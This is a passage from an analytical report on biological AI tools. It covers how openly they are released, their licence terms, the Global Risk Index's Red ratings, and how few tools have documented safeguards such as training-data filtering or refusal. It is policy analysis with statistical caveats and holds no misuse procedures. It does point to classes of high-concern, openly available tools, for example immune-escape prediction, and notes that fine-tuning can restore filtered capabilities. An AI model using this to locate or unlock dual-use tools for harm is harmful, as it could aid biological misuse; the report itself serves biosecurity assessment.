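Developers seem to rarely restrict access on purpose to tools they have described in public. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database, or about 45, are available solely through an API. The database includes a little over 20 frontier LLMs, and some of them are probably in this group. If all of them were, about 2% of the other models would be API-only.

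Restriction may be more common among the 57 finalists in the Global Risk Index, ten of which had no open component. The finalists are state-of-the-art tools, so more of them may be worth money to their developers. Some of the ten may still be free to use through a web page, and the figure doesn't show why their developers didn't release the files.

Models are harder to judge when their papers don't say whether they're available. Up to 42% of the models in Epoch AI's database, or about 500, may have none of the four parts recorded as open. Epoch AI hasn't published the share tagged "unreleased", which would show how many papers explicitly say the model isn't available. Some of the 500 or so probably do have public files. In other cases, the researchers may not have had time to tidy up their code, so the tool is unavailable even though nobody decided to restrict access.

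Explicit restrictions are unusual, and developers usually share at least part of a published biological tool. Far fewer tools are fully open, according to the available records, but nobody has measured this properly.

Good open tools can be easy to find even when the percentage of tools that are fully open is low. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes an active open-source community. Its examples include Boltz-2, which is widely used to predict protein structures, and RFdiffusion3, a recent protein generator. Someone who needs a structure predictor can download Boltz-2, so it matters little to them whether the developers of lesser-known predictors have released their weights.

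## Are the tools judged most dangerous released more cautiously?

Someone looking for a tool to misuse would care about a few capable tools and very little about the average one. The Global Risk Index is the only one of the three main inventories that rates how worrying each tool is. Its most quoted figure is that 61.5% of the Red tools, the group of highest concern, were fully open, or 8 of the 13.

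This figure alone doesn't show that developers take no special care with dangerous tools, because it covers only the Red tools, and being open probably helped some of them get that rating. Chan and colleagues report that the index team also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. On the available evidence, developers probably release the more dangerous tools about as openly as the others.

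### How the team rated the tools

Zakaria lists three ways the team assessed the 57 finalists: misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and "risk chain mapping". The team then gave each tool a composite score.

A misuse-relevant capability is something a tool can do that would help a person cause harm. The team defined these capabilities separately for each category of tool, because a program that plans experiments has little in common with one that designs small molecules. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes reviewing such tools before anyone builds them, describes the index's scale as running from "very low" to "critical". A tool's level depends partly on which properties of a pathogen it could help to change.

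Maturity is presumably how close a tool is to reliable everyday use, and availability is how easily someone can get it. Both affect whether anyone could use a tool's capabilities.

Risk chain mapping links a tool to the steps someone would have to complete to develop a biological weapon. Someone who gets help with one step must still complete the others. Chan and colleagues report that hands-on skill and laboratory work remain substantial barriers, and that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation. A Red rating therefore doesn't mean that a tool can produce a weapon. Zakaria describes the assessment as a way to choose tools for deeper study, such as interactive or computational tests.

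### The results

The team rated 13 tools Red (23%), 15 Amber (26%) and the other 29 neither (51%). RAND describes Red as a sign of high concern and Amber as a reason for case-by-case follow-up. The three groups are labelled "recommended action", "consider action" and "no immediate action required" on Zakaria's slides.

Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Public health researchers also want those predictions, because they help to spot worrying variants before they spread. Hanke and colleagues cite a separate expert ranking that also places immune escape among the most concerning capabilities, so the index team doesn't seem to be alone in this judgement.

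Hanke and colleagues also cite the index for the view that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk. The index rates only a narrow majority of tools, 29 of 57, as "no immediate action required", which is a weaker verdict than "no substantial risk". But these 57 came from the more capable end of the field, so the proportion of low-risk tools in the whole field is probably much higher.

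Manlangit and colleagues found more tools in need of immediate action (rated Red) in protein engineering than in any other category. This could be because the field is very large, rather than because its tools are more likely to be Red. They counted 361 protein engineering models in Epoch AI's data, which would be about 30% of the 2026 database. If the category also supplied 30% of the finalists, or about 17 tools, it could easily have the most Red tools even if every category had the same rate. Its lead may also be only one or two tools, since the 13 Red tools are spread over up to eight categories.

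### What "fully open" means here

Chan and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both quote the 61.5% figure without saying which components a developer had to release. Chan and colleagues report it alongside the share of finalists with at least one open component (82.5%), so "fully open" presumably means that every component the team counted was public. That standard is much harder to meet if the team counted training data than if it counted only code and weights. Zakaria's slide seems to describe the same result more loosely, saying that "over 60%" of the tools are "open source".

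The exact definition of "fully open" makes little difference to someone who wants to run one of the eight fully open tools, because any sensible definition includes the code to run the tool and its weights, if it has any.

The definition of "fully open" matters more for the other five Red tools. If it required releasing training data, a tool could have been excluded just because its developers withheld that data, even though anyone could download and run it. Others of the five may be free to use on a web page. Any competent user can therefore probably use at least 8 of the 13 Red tools, and possibly all 13.

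Some developers restrict powerful tools. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that stick to a chosen target, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But restricting access can protect a developer's business as well as the public, so even a completely closed Red tool wouldn't be clear evidence of caution.

### Comparing the Red tools with the rest

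Whether developers are more cautious with Red tools depends on how openly they release the Amber tools and the remaining 29. The 61.5% figure does not cover those tools, but combining it with the 82.5% figure gives some limits on how open they are.

Of the 57 finalists, 47 (82.5%) had at least one open component. Those 47 include the eight fully open Red tools and could include all 13 Red tools, so between 34 and 39 of the 44 non-Red tools had an open component.

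| Group | Tools | At least one open component | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 8 to 13 (62–100%) | 8 (61.5%) |
| Amber and the remaining tools | 44 | 34 to 39 (77–89%) | 0 to 39 (0–89%) |
| All finalists | 57 | 47 (82.5%) | 8 to 47 (14–82.5%) |

On the easier test, the Red tools could be either more or less open than the others. On the harder test, the range for the others is so wide that it's nearly useless. Developers released the Red tools more cautiously if more than about 27 of the 44 are fully open, and less cautiously if fewer are.

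Epoch AI's 2026 database is not a reliable baseline for comparing dangerous tools with ordinary ones. At most 23% of its 1,196 models have every part on record as open, compared with 61.5% of the dangerous tools. But Epoch AI's list includes many obscure models, its records probably miss many public weights, and its definition of openness may differ from the index team's. Any of these could produce a large gap between the two percentages, even if dangerous tools are no more open than ordinary ones.

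### Availability counted towards the rating

Even exact figures for all three groups would be hard to interpret, because the ratings depended partly on availability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the top group, Red, as having high misuse potential "due to dangerous capabilities and accessibility". An open tool was therefore more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with equal capabilities.

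Suppose a team rates 100 tools, of which 20 have critical capabilities, 40 have high capabilities and 40 have low capabilities, and half of the tools at each level are open. If the team marks only the critical tools Red, 50% of the Red tools are open, the same share as among the other tools.

Now suppose the team also considers availability, and marks a tool Red if its capabilities are critical, or if they are high and the tool is open. This makes 40 tools Red, 20 with critical capabilities and 20 with high ones, and 30 of the 40 (75%) are open. Of the other 60 tools, 20 (33%) are open. Red tools are now more than twice as likely to be open as the rest, even though the developers released dangerous tools just as openly as other tools.

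The same rule could also hide caution. If developers had opened only 6 of the 20 critical tools instead of 10, 26 of the 40 Red tools (65%) would still be open, compared with 33% of the others. Someone reading those percentages would conclude that developers were reckless with dangerous tools, even though they had been more careful with the most dangerous ones.

The effect in the real index depends on how heavily the composite score weighted availability, which RAND's public summary doesn't give. The effect would be small if availability only settled borderline cases, but it might explain a good part of the 61.5% if availability could move a tool up a whole group.

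Maturity may add to the effect. Open tools tend to attract more users, who report faults and test the tools on new problems, so these tools probably mature sooner. An index that gave points for maturity would then indirectly raise their scores a second time.

A group of tools selected partly for being available is a bad sample for finding out how available dangerous tools are. The scoring is still reasonable, because a government deciding which tools to examine first should probably start with those that anyone can download. Hanke and colleagues propose a similar rule for their own reviews. They would give a model a higher risk score the more openly its developers plan to release it, since malicious users could run and modify it undetected.

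### Capability on its own

Chan and colleagues also report no correlation between capability and accessibility. This finding avoids the problem because it uses the separate scores for each, not the rating that combines them. If developers held back their more dangerous tools, tools with higher capability scores would tend to be less accessible. The team found neither that pattern nor the opposite, so the index also doesn't support the idea that dangerous tools are unusually open.

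This is better evidence than the 61.5%, but it is still fairly weak. Chan and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without a correlation coefficient (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together). If they ran a standard test on all 57 finalists, the coefficient would have had to be above about 0.26 or below about −0.26 to be statistically significant. The true coefficient would have to be about 0.36 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a pattern. Developers could therefore be somewhat more careful with dangerous tools without the test detecting it.

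A correlation over the whole scale could also miss a change at the very top. Developers might treat tools with very low, low and medium capabilities alike, and be more careful only with the few critical ones. The index team also could not have assessed tools whose existence was kept secret, which is the most cautious option a developer has.

### How much 13 tools can show

There are only 13 Red tools, so reclassifying one would change the fully open share by 7.7 percentage points. The share would be 54% if seven tools were fully open instead of eight, and 69% if nine were.

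A Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample. If p is the share observed, n is the number of tools and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 of 13, the interval is 0.589 ± 0.234, or about 36% to 82%. If the 13 tools were a random sample from a much larger population of equally worrying tools, the data would be compatible with any share of that population in this range being fully open.

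The 13 tools aren't a random sample, because the team hand-picked the finalists for variety. The interval is therefore only an illustration, and it doesn't account for any bias in that selection. Someone who only wants to know about these 13 tools doesn't need an interval. Eight of them were fully open, unless the team made a mistake about a tool's rating or its files.

Small differences in judgement about the ratings could also change the result. Some of the 15 Amber tools may have nearly been rated Red. If slightly stricter reviewers had moved two fully open tools from Amber to Red, the fully open share would be 10 of 15, or 67%. If those two tools had been closed, it would be 8 of 15, or 53%. Hanke and colleagues warn that even experts apply terms in this field differently. For the reviews they propose, they recommend standard criteria with worked examples and at least two independent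 reviewers for each case.

A comparison between the Red tools and the rest would have the same weakness. Suppose that 34 of the other 44 finalists (77%) were fully open, compared with 62% of the Red tools. If someone assigned the 13 Red labels at random among the 57 tools, the Red group would trail by at least that much about one time in five, so the gap would be only weak evidence of caution.

### Withholding the names

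The index's main strength is its structured method with written criteria, which another group of experts could apply to next year's tools. They couldn't do that with a list based only on someone's impression of which tools are alarming. Hanke and colleagues don't include a numerical scale in their own proposal, because they think it would require more research and data.

They also report the index team's first recommendation, that developers and funders should use the criteria before funding or building a tool. They add that the team designed the criteria for finished tools, so it isn't yet clear how well they would work on plans. (Hanke isn't a complete outsider, being on RAND's list of team members for the index's planned successor.)

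The team didn't name the finalists, so outsiders can't repeat the ratings to check the verdicts, or find out whether developers have since published the missing parts of the five Red tools that weren't fully open. They also can't tell whether several of the 13 Red tools came from one laboratory. If four of the eight fully open ones came from a single group that publishes everything, the 61.5% would partly reflect that group's policy and would be even weaker evidence about developers in general.

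The secrecy does limit the hazard, though, particularly for the eight fully open tools, because their developers couldn't withdraw them if a public list drew the attention of people who might misuse them. Manlangit and colleagues were also cautious. They name some well-known protein engineering tools but assess the tools as a category, and they kept the files that link particular tools to risks out of their public code repository.

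The groups can be compared even if the tools' names stay secret. The comparison requires only the number of fully open tools among the 15 Amber tools and among the remaining 29, and those two totals wouldn't identify any tool.

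## What do the licences allow?

The inventories record very little about licences, so they can't show how many biological AI tools a company may use or a researcher may pass on. The licences range from those that let anyone do almost anything with a tool to those that rule out drug discovery even at a university. Developers often put different terms on a tool's code, weights and outputs.

### What the inventories recorded

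Of the three main inventories, only Epoch AI's first database is known to have categories for terms of use. It divided downloadable weights into "unrestricted", "restricted use" and "non-commercial", but its documentation doesn't give the number of models in each category. A count would cover little of the list anyway, because the model access field is mostly empty and also has options for unreleased and API-only models. The documentation also mistakenly explains the three categories under the field for training code instead of the one for model access, and it never defines "restricted use".

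Epoch AI's 2026 database has no licence field, so its percentages for open code and weights measure how often files are public, not what people may do with them. Gemini could tag weights as open if they were downloadable, whatever the terms, and could tag training code as "open source" if it was in a public repository. Code that outsiders have no permission to reuse could therefore get the same tag as code under the MIT licence. A column for notes on accessibility may mention some licences, but Epoch AI hasn't published any figures from it.

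The figures quoted from the Global Risk Index have no breakdown by licence either.

Toolome's *The directory of AI tools for biology* sorts tools by licence into permissive, copyleft, proprietary, non-commercial, mixed and unknown. It is a website with 327 entries that its editors check by hand, not a research survey, and some entries are benchmarks or laboratory services. Of the 13 entries released between 3 and 12 November 2026, six had permissive terms, one was non-commercial and one was proprietary. The other five were listed as "unknown", including one that Toolome also labels "open source". Thirteen entries are far too few for a percentage, but they suggest that a language model reading papers would often struggle to identify the licence terms.

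### The main kinds of terms

Anyone can generally use permissively licensed work for any purpose, according to The Turing Way, a guide to open research. The main permissive licences here are MIT and Apache 2.0. Copyleft licences also allow any use, but people who pass on a modified version must keep it under the same terms. Argonne National Laboratory's *Licensing* (2025), a set of training slides, counts both kinds as open. It contrasts them with proprietary licences, which typically let people use software but restrict redistribution or access to the source code.

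A non-commercial licence lets people use a tool as long as they aren't trying to make money from it. The Turing Way classes software with this restriction as proprietary, even if anyone can download it. The terms are used inconsistently, though, and Toolome describes one recent tool as "open source (non-commercial)".

Some developers write their own terms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that predicts how DNA controls genes, separately define the weights, the outputs and "output derivatives". Output derivatives include pictures, descriptions and further predictions substantially based on an output. Such definitions let a developer restrict the results as well as the model. Other custom licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares a modified model to include the same list.

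Researchers also sometimes publish code with no licence. Copyright law then reserves most rights to them by default, so other people can read the code but have no general permission to modify or share it. A company's lawyers would probably tell staff not to use such code, but a graduate student might never notice that the licence is missing.

Training data can also have their own terms. The Protein Data Bank is free of copyright restrictions, while UniProt, a database of protein sequences, requires users to give credit.

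### Five releases compared

The code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* originally had a non-commercial licence, but the current instructions list it under Apache 2.0, so it now counts as open source even in the strict sense. The form for requesting the model's weights still lists the old licence, so a survey could easily record outdated terms.

Getting the weights still requires Google's permission, which is available only to people at non-commercial organisations. They may share the weights only within their organisation. They can publish and adapt the model's predictions for non-commercial purposes, but may not use them to train a similar structure predictor. Anyone who shares a prediction must pass on these terms.

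OpenFold3 is an attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 3, led by a laboratory at Columbia University. OpenFold offers its repository for academic and commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes a use that this licence permits and AlphaFold 3's terms would forbid. Five drug companies are each training a copy of the model on roughly 4,000 to 8,000 protein–drug pairs from their own libraries, and a central service combines the trained copies without access to the data.

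EvolutionaryScale has replaced ESM3-open's restrictive licence with a permissive one. In 2024, users had to accept a custom licence and share information about themselves to download the model, listed as *esm3-sm-open-v1*. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* banned using the model or its outputs commercially or in drug discovery. It also banned using the outputs to train other large language models or protein structure predictors. EvolutionaryScale now offers the weights and source code under the MIT licence, which has none of these restrictions.

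The research organisation Biohub developed ESMFold2, a newer structure predictor in the same family, and releases it under the MIT licence. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* also asks users to follow an acceptable use policy. The MIT licence doesn't require this, so the policy looks more like a request than a rule for someone who runs the model on their own computer.

AlphaGenome 2 came out on 11 November 2026. According to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*, Google DeepMind released a software kit under the Apache 2.0 licence but did not release the model's weights. The kit sends queries to the model through an API that is free for non-commercial use. Users may not train other models on the results. Companies must use a private preview or Google's cloud service.

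| Release | Code | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaFold 3** | Apache 2.0 | On request, for non-commercial organisations only | Non-commercial; no training of similar models |
| **OpenFold3** | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use allowed | No extra restrictions |
| **ESM3-open, 2024 terms** | Custom non-commercial licence | Same licence as the code | Non-commercial; no drug discovery; no training of similar models |
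| **ESM3-open, current terms** | MIT | MIT | No extra restrictions |
| **ESMFold2** | MIT | MIT | No extra restrictions |
| **AlphaGenome 2** | Apache 2.0, for the kit only | Not released | Non-commercial; no training of other models |

All five releases now have some code under MIT or Apache 2.0, but only three let a company use the model freely. So the licence on a code repository can mislead people about how they may use the whole tool.

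The next table applies each survey's published categories to the same releases. Some of the releases came out after the surveys, so the table shows the labels they should get, not entries in the surveys' databases. The last column is less certain because the index's list of components isn't public.

| Release | Epoch AI, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Global Risk Index: at least one open component? |
|---|---|---|---|
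| **AlphaFold 3** | Hosted access, or non-commercial weights if access on request counts as public | Open inference code; web interface | Probably |
| **OpenFold3** | Unrestricted weights | Open inference code; open weights | Yes |
| **ESM3-open, 2024 terms** | Non-commercial weights | Open inference code; open weights | Probably |
| **ESM3-open, current terms** | Unrestricted weights | Open inference code; open weights | Yes |
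| **ESMFold2** | Unrestricted weights, or restricted use if the policy counts | Open inference code; open weights; API access | Yes |
| **AlphaGenome 2** | API access | API access | Only if the kit counts |

ESM3-open gets the same labels under Epoch AI's 2026 categories before and after its change of licence, even though the old licence gave drug companies no right to use the model and the new one lets them build products with it. The identical labels matter less for assessing misuse, because people could download and run the weights under either licence.

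### What a licence can do for biosecurity

Licences are most likely to deter people with something to lose. A drug company that broke AlphaFold 3's terms would risk a lawsuit and its reputation, so a non-commercial clause probably deters most companies. It is unlikely to stop someone planning a biological attack, because they are already willing to do something far worse than breach a contract and the developer is unlikely to find out.

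A non-commercial clause is also a poor safeguard against misuse, because a university researcher with harmful plans could meet it while a company developing a vaccine couldn't. The first page of the AlphaFold 3 request form asks for the applicant's name, work email, country and organisation, and for a website that confirms the organisation exists.

Google's process for distributing the weights offers a little more protection than the terms do. Google DeepMind records each applicant and puts a unique identifier in each copy of the file, which could help it trace a leak. But this works only because people must apply to get the weights. By contrast, ESM3-open's 2024 licence let users give copies to other non-commercial users if they included the agreement, so someone could get the model from a colleague without registering with EvolutionaryScale.

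Many restrictive terms seem designed mainly to protect revenue. The ESM3-open agreement's own use restrictions covered commerce, drug discovery and competing models. It also required users to obey export laws and left other prohibited uses to a separate policy. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs, alone and with pharmaceutical partners, when the public server was limited to non-commercial use.

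DeepMind did give safety as a reason when it released AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. According to the ASBMB essay, it published the source code but held back parts of the model to prevent potentially unsafe uses. Unlike a licence clause about how files may be used, withholding them is a real obstacle to such uses.

Strict terms on one tool also achieve little if a similar tool has looser ones. Biohub reports that ESMFold2, which anyone can download, matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. OpenFold3 is another alternative, although Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that some differences from AlphaFold 3 remain. Someone who wants to predict a protein structure for a bad purpose would probably find either alternative good enough.

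It's also hard to tighten a licence later. Apache 2.0 is explicitly irrevocable for people who keep to its terms, so a developer who became worried about a tool could put new versions under stricter terms but couldn't cancel existing users' permission.

Licences could still help a bit with modified models. Suppose a developer leaves dangerous viruses out of the training data, and someone else fine-tunes the model on those viruses and posts the result. The MIT licence allows this, but a custom licence could forbid it, which would give the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove the modified version. That might make ready-made versions harder for less skilled people to find, though it wouldn't stop a skilled person from fine-tuning the model privately.

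Any such benefit has to be weighed against the harm of keeping out legitimate users. Australian BioCommons' *Removing barriers* reports that academic and industry researchers worked together to make a popular protein design package free for commercial use, and describes the earlier restriction as a significant barrier for biotechnology companies. These companies are the users a non-commercial clause is most likely to stop, and some of them develop vaccines and treatments.

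## How many tools have safeguards, and of what kind?

Licences do little to stop deliberate misuse, so any real protection built into a biological AI tool has to come from safeguards, which very few tools have. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its 2026 database. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier LLMs, and the rate among all other models was 1.4%.

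### Two counts that look alike

In early 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of the roughly 360 models on Epoch AI's first list had safeguards, or about ten models at most. The 2026 figure is similar, at 3.2%, but the two counts covered different kinds of model and used different definitions, so they don't show whether the rate has changed.

The two datasets differ most in their coverage of frontier LLMs. The first list's entry conditions presumably ruled out general-purpose chatbots, while the second database includes just over 20, nearly all with safeguards. Without these LLMs, the 2026 figure drops to 1.4%. If Epoch AI had included 50 frontier LLMs with the same rate of safeguards, the figure would have been just over 5%, with no change in the biology models.

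Comparing "fewer than 3%" with 1.4% avoids this problem, but it doesn't show a fall either. The first list favoured prominent models, and Villalobos and Atanasov noted that the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. They also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas the 2026 results list those separately. Both differences would raise the earlier figure. But the first list also includes historically important models from years when few developers discussed misuse, which would lower it. The rate for comparable biology models could therefore have risen or fallen.

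The figure of 3% of 375 tools in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* looks like the same 2025 count, not a separate survey.

### How many models that is

Epoch AI publishes its safeguard results only as percentages. But when a group is small, only a few counts round to the published percentage, so readers can work out the likely counts.

The percentages imply that 38 of the 1,196 models have safeguards, including 21 of the 22 frontier LLMs and 17 of the 1,174 other models. These are the only counts that round to 3.2% overall, 95% for frontier LLMs and 1.4% for other models.

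| Group | Models | Models with safeguards (inferred) | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,196 | 38 | 3.2% |
| Frontier LLMs | 22 (inferred) | 21 | 95% |
| All other models | 1,174 (inferred) | 17 | 1.4% |
| Notable models | 72 | 25 | 35% |

The published percentages for types of safeguard fit these totals too. For example, 65% of the biology models with safeguards used one type, which matches 11 out of 17 after rounding, but no whole number out of 16. The counts are still inferences and would be wrong if Epoch AI left some models out of a denominator without saying so.

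The 35% for notable models mostly reflects frontier LLMs. If all 22 of them are labelled notable, which seems likely, they account for 21 of the 25 notable models with safeguards. That leaves four of the 50 notable biology models (8%), compared with 13 of the 1,124 less prominent ones (1.2%). The gap fits what Villalobos and Atanasov noticed about more capable models, but four models are weak evidence. Epoch AI's staff also reviewed the notable models by hand, so they may have found safeguards that a language model would have missed in the less prominent ones.

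### What counts as a safeguard

Epoch AI had Gemini answer two questions about each paper, which were whether the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse their work and what concrete action they had taken about it. A paper that only argues that the benefits outweigh the risk would get "yes" for the first question and "none described" for the second.

The rule also excludes several things that might look like safeguards. Considering whether to remove dangerous data doesn't count unless the authors confirm that they removed it. Leaving out sequences for copyright reasons doesn't count, nor does limiting queries to keep a server running smoothly.

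Developers can consider a model's biosecurity risk without adding anything that counts as a safeguard. *Protein Set Transformer* introduces a model of viral genomes whose developers judged its biosecurity risk to be low, noting that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and only 1% infect mammals. They may well be right, but they didn't remove those viruses or restrict the model because of them, so under Epoch AI's rule the model would probably have no safeguard.

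Promises don't count as safeguards either. In its launch announcement, *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale committed to evaluating the risks of its models before public deployment and to adopting "precautionary guardrails". The filtered training data of ESM3-open counts as a safeguard, but these commitments are statements of intent.

The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, by contrast, lists a statement acknowledging dual-use risk as a "biosecurity action". It lists four actions by the developers of AlphaFold 3: acknowledging dual-use risk, consulting experts, testing for dual-use risk and holding community consultations. None of these would count as a safeguard in Epoch AI's 3.2% figure, though the testing and perhaps the expert consultation would count in its separate figures on risk. The AlphaFold 3 web server also blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*,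 and this restriction would count as a safeguard in the 3.2% figure.

A survey that used the repository's rule could therefore report a much higher percentage for the same tools. Epoch AI recorded acknowledgements of risk but gives no figure for them, so it isn't clear how much higher the percentage would be. Epoch AI's stricter rule seems better for judging protection, because acknowledging a risk doesn't make a tool harder to misuse.

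Epoch AI reports separately that 2.5% of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment before release and 2.3% had a risk-related evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Frontier LLMs made up most of both groups.

### The types of safeguard

Frontier LLMs and biology models tend to have different safeguards. This table shows each type of safeguard as a share of the models that have any safeguard, with the inferred number of models in brackets. A model can have more than one type. A dash means Epoch AI's text gives no figure.

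| Type | Frontier LLMs with safeguards (21) | Biology models with safeguards (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering during use | 95% (20) | 6% (1) |
| Access limits | 62% (13) | – |
| Post-training techniques | – | 65% (11) |
| Filtered training data | – | 35% (6) |

The percentages for each type of safeguard count only models that have safeguards. Among frontier LLMs, 95% have safeguards, and 95% of those filter during use. Among biology models with safeguards, 35% have filtered training data, but that is only six models, or about 0.5% of all 1,174 biology models.

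#### Filtering during use

Filtering during use means checking users' requests or the model's outputs and blocking anything dangerous. It suits frontier LLMs, most of which run on company servers, better than biology models that people can download.

Requests to biology models also give a filter less information. A chatbot's user often explains what they want and why, but a protein generator may receive only a description of a molecule. Chan and colleagues point out that biological foundation models don't represent intent and can't refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

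Filtering is possible for such tools, though. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has developed a method for screening the inputs to protein design tools, and NTI's *Risky Business* describes this method as the first of its kind.

#### Post-training techniques

Of the 17 biology models with safeguards, 11 used post-training techniques. This seems odd if biology models can't refuse requests, because Epoch AI's first example of such a technique is fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for pathogen sequences.

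This may be partly because "biology models" here means everything except frontier LLMs, including research agents that run on ordinary language models. An agent can refuse a request written in English. Several of the 11 could be agents, but Epoch AI doesn't name them.

The labels may also be part of the explanation. In Epoch AI's published instructions, "post-training safety techniques" include programs that block hazardous outputs and checks on user inputs. Most people would call both filtering during use. The instructions have no separate option for filtering during use or for access limits, so someone must have added those labels later, perhaps when staff checked the entries by hand. If staff relabelled the frontier LLMs more thoroughly than the biology models, some of the 11 may really be filters, in which case the contrast between 95% and 6% is partly an artefact.

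#### Filtered training data

Filtering the training data suits developers who want to publish their weights. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are the two best-known examples.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data, but kept those that infect bacteria. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues tested whether this had weakened the model as intended. Its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next letter of a sequence, was high for the excluded viruses. Evo 2's scores for mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans also had no correlation with the effects that laboratories had measured, although the model did well on bacterial and human proteins.

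ESM3-open's developers filtered out viral sequences and select agents, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they could seriously threaten health or agriculture.

The six models with filtered data may reflect fewer than six decisions to filter. Evo 2 comes in two sizes (7 billion and 40 billion parameters) and may account for two of the six, because Epoch AI lists variants separately. One of Epoch AI's extraction passes recorded safeguards for each paper, not for each model. If a paper introduced several models and its authors filtered the data for only one, the others could have been counted as filtered too, unless staff caught the mistake.

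### What the count misses

Epoch AI's staff checked every entry that listed a safeguard, which should have removed most false ones. But apart from the notable models, nobody seems to have checked the roughly 1,100 entries that listed none. If Gemini missed a safeguard in 1% of those, the number of biology models with safeguards would rise from 17 (1.4%) to 28 (2.4%).

Some safeguards don't appear in a paper. A developer who runs a tool on a server can add a filter months after publication, or not disclose it to avoid helping people get around it. Even a developer who is open about safeguards may describe them in only one place. EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement for ESM3, for example, doesn't mention that the training data was filtered. Companies that release frontier LLMs usually publish long safety documents alongside them, whereas a biologist's journal article may have only a paragraph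 on misuse, or nothing. Differences in what developers write down probably explain some of the gap between 95% and 1.4%, but it seems very unlikely that they explain most of it.

Access limits are especially easy to miss, because the published instructions gave Gemini no obvious place to record them. Epoch AI's general definition of a safeguard includes restrictions on who can use a model. But if a laboratory shared a tool only with researchers it had vetted, Gemini might have classed that as a post-training technique or left it out. Similarly, a model that was never released would have no safeguard on record unless its developer took some further step and described it, even though outsiders can't easily misuse a model they can't get.

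The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions watermarking, which means marking a tool's outputs so that others can recognise where they came from. Watermarking doesn't fit neatly into any of Epoch AI's types.

#### Tools that may not need safeguards

A low percentage of tools with safeguards is worrying only if the tools without them could do harm, and many probably couldn't do much. A model that predicts whether the body will absorb a drug, for example, would be little use to someone planning an attack, and its developers would have nothing obvious to filter out. But it lowers the safeguard rate just as much as an unprotected tool for making a virus more transmissible.

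By the published count, 17 of the 1,174 biology models (1.4%) have safeguards. How much this matters depends on how many models need them, which nobody knows. Suppose 5% do, or about 59 models. Developers could then have protected anywhere from none of those 59 to 29% of them, depending on how many of the 17 models with safeguards are among them.

Experts don't agree on which tools belong in that group. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that managed access is probably not the right measure for current design tools. One reason is that security experts haven't spelled out which threats developers should guard against. Another is that the academic groups that commonly build these tools couldn't afford it. But Rivera expects that more capable tools could justify stricter measures fairly soon.

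A better measure would be the share of the most worrying tools that have safeguards. The Global Risk Index team and Epoch AI could calculate this privately for the 13 Red tools and publish only that figure.

### Whether the safeguards work

Epoch AI counted safeguards but did not test them, and it warns that having a safeguard isn't evidence that a model can't be used for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many safeguards for biological tools have not been thoroughly tested.

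Counting the tools that have safeguards doesn't measure how well those safeguards work. A language model that refuses 40% of dangerous questions and one that refuses 99% could both be counted as having a safeguard. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports how often 52 AI models from 10 major developers refused dangerous questions about biology. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and every model with open weights refused less than half of the questions. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller, so they aren't typical of the 22 frontier LLMs in Epoch AI's database.

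Nobody has published a comparable test for the 17 biology models. Brixi and colleagues showed that filtering weakened Evo 2 on the viruses they had left out of its training data, but they tested the model as released, without further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective but that further training could restore the lost capabilities.

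Researchers are working on safeguards that would be harder to undo. Chan and colleagues describe a way to "lock" the weights of open genomic models, which can make common kinds of fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted capabilities without changing the model's initial behaviour. Epoch AI cautions that there may be technical limits to how secure a model with open weights can be. An open model with filtered data and a hosted model with a well-tested filter each count as one model with a safeguard, although the hosted one is probably much harder to misuse.

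## Do universities and companies release their tools differently?

People often say that universities release their biological AI tools openly and companies keep theirs closed. Steph Guerra of RAND made a similar point in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), noting that many tools and data from drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted. Guerra was more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes.

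The claim may well be right on average, especially if it includes the tools that drug companies use in-house. But nobody seems to have measured it across hundreds of tools. The three main inventories don't appear to include openness figures by type of developer, and several of the best-known tools don't fit the pattern.

### Who builds the tools

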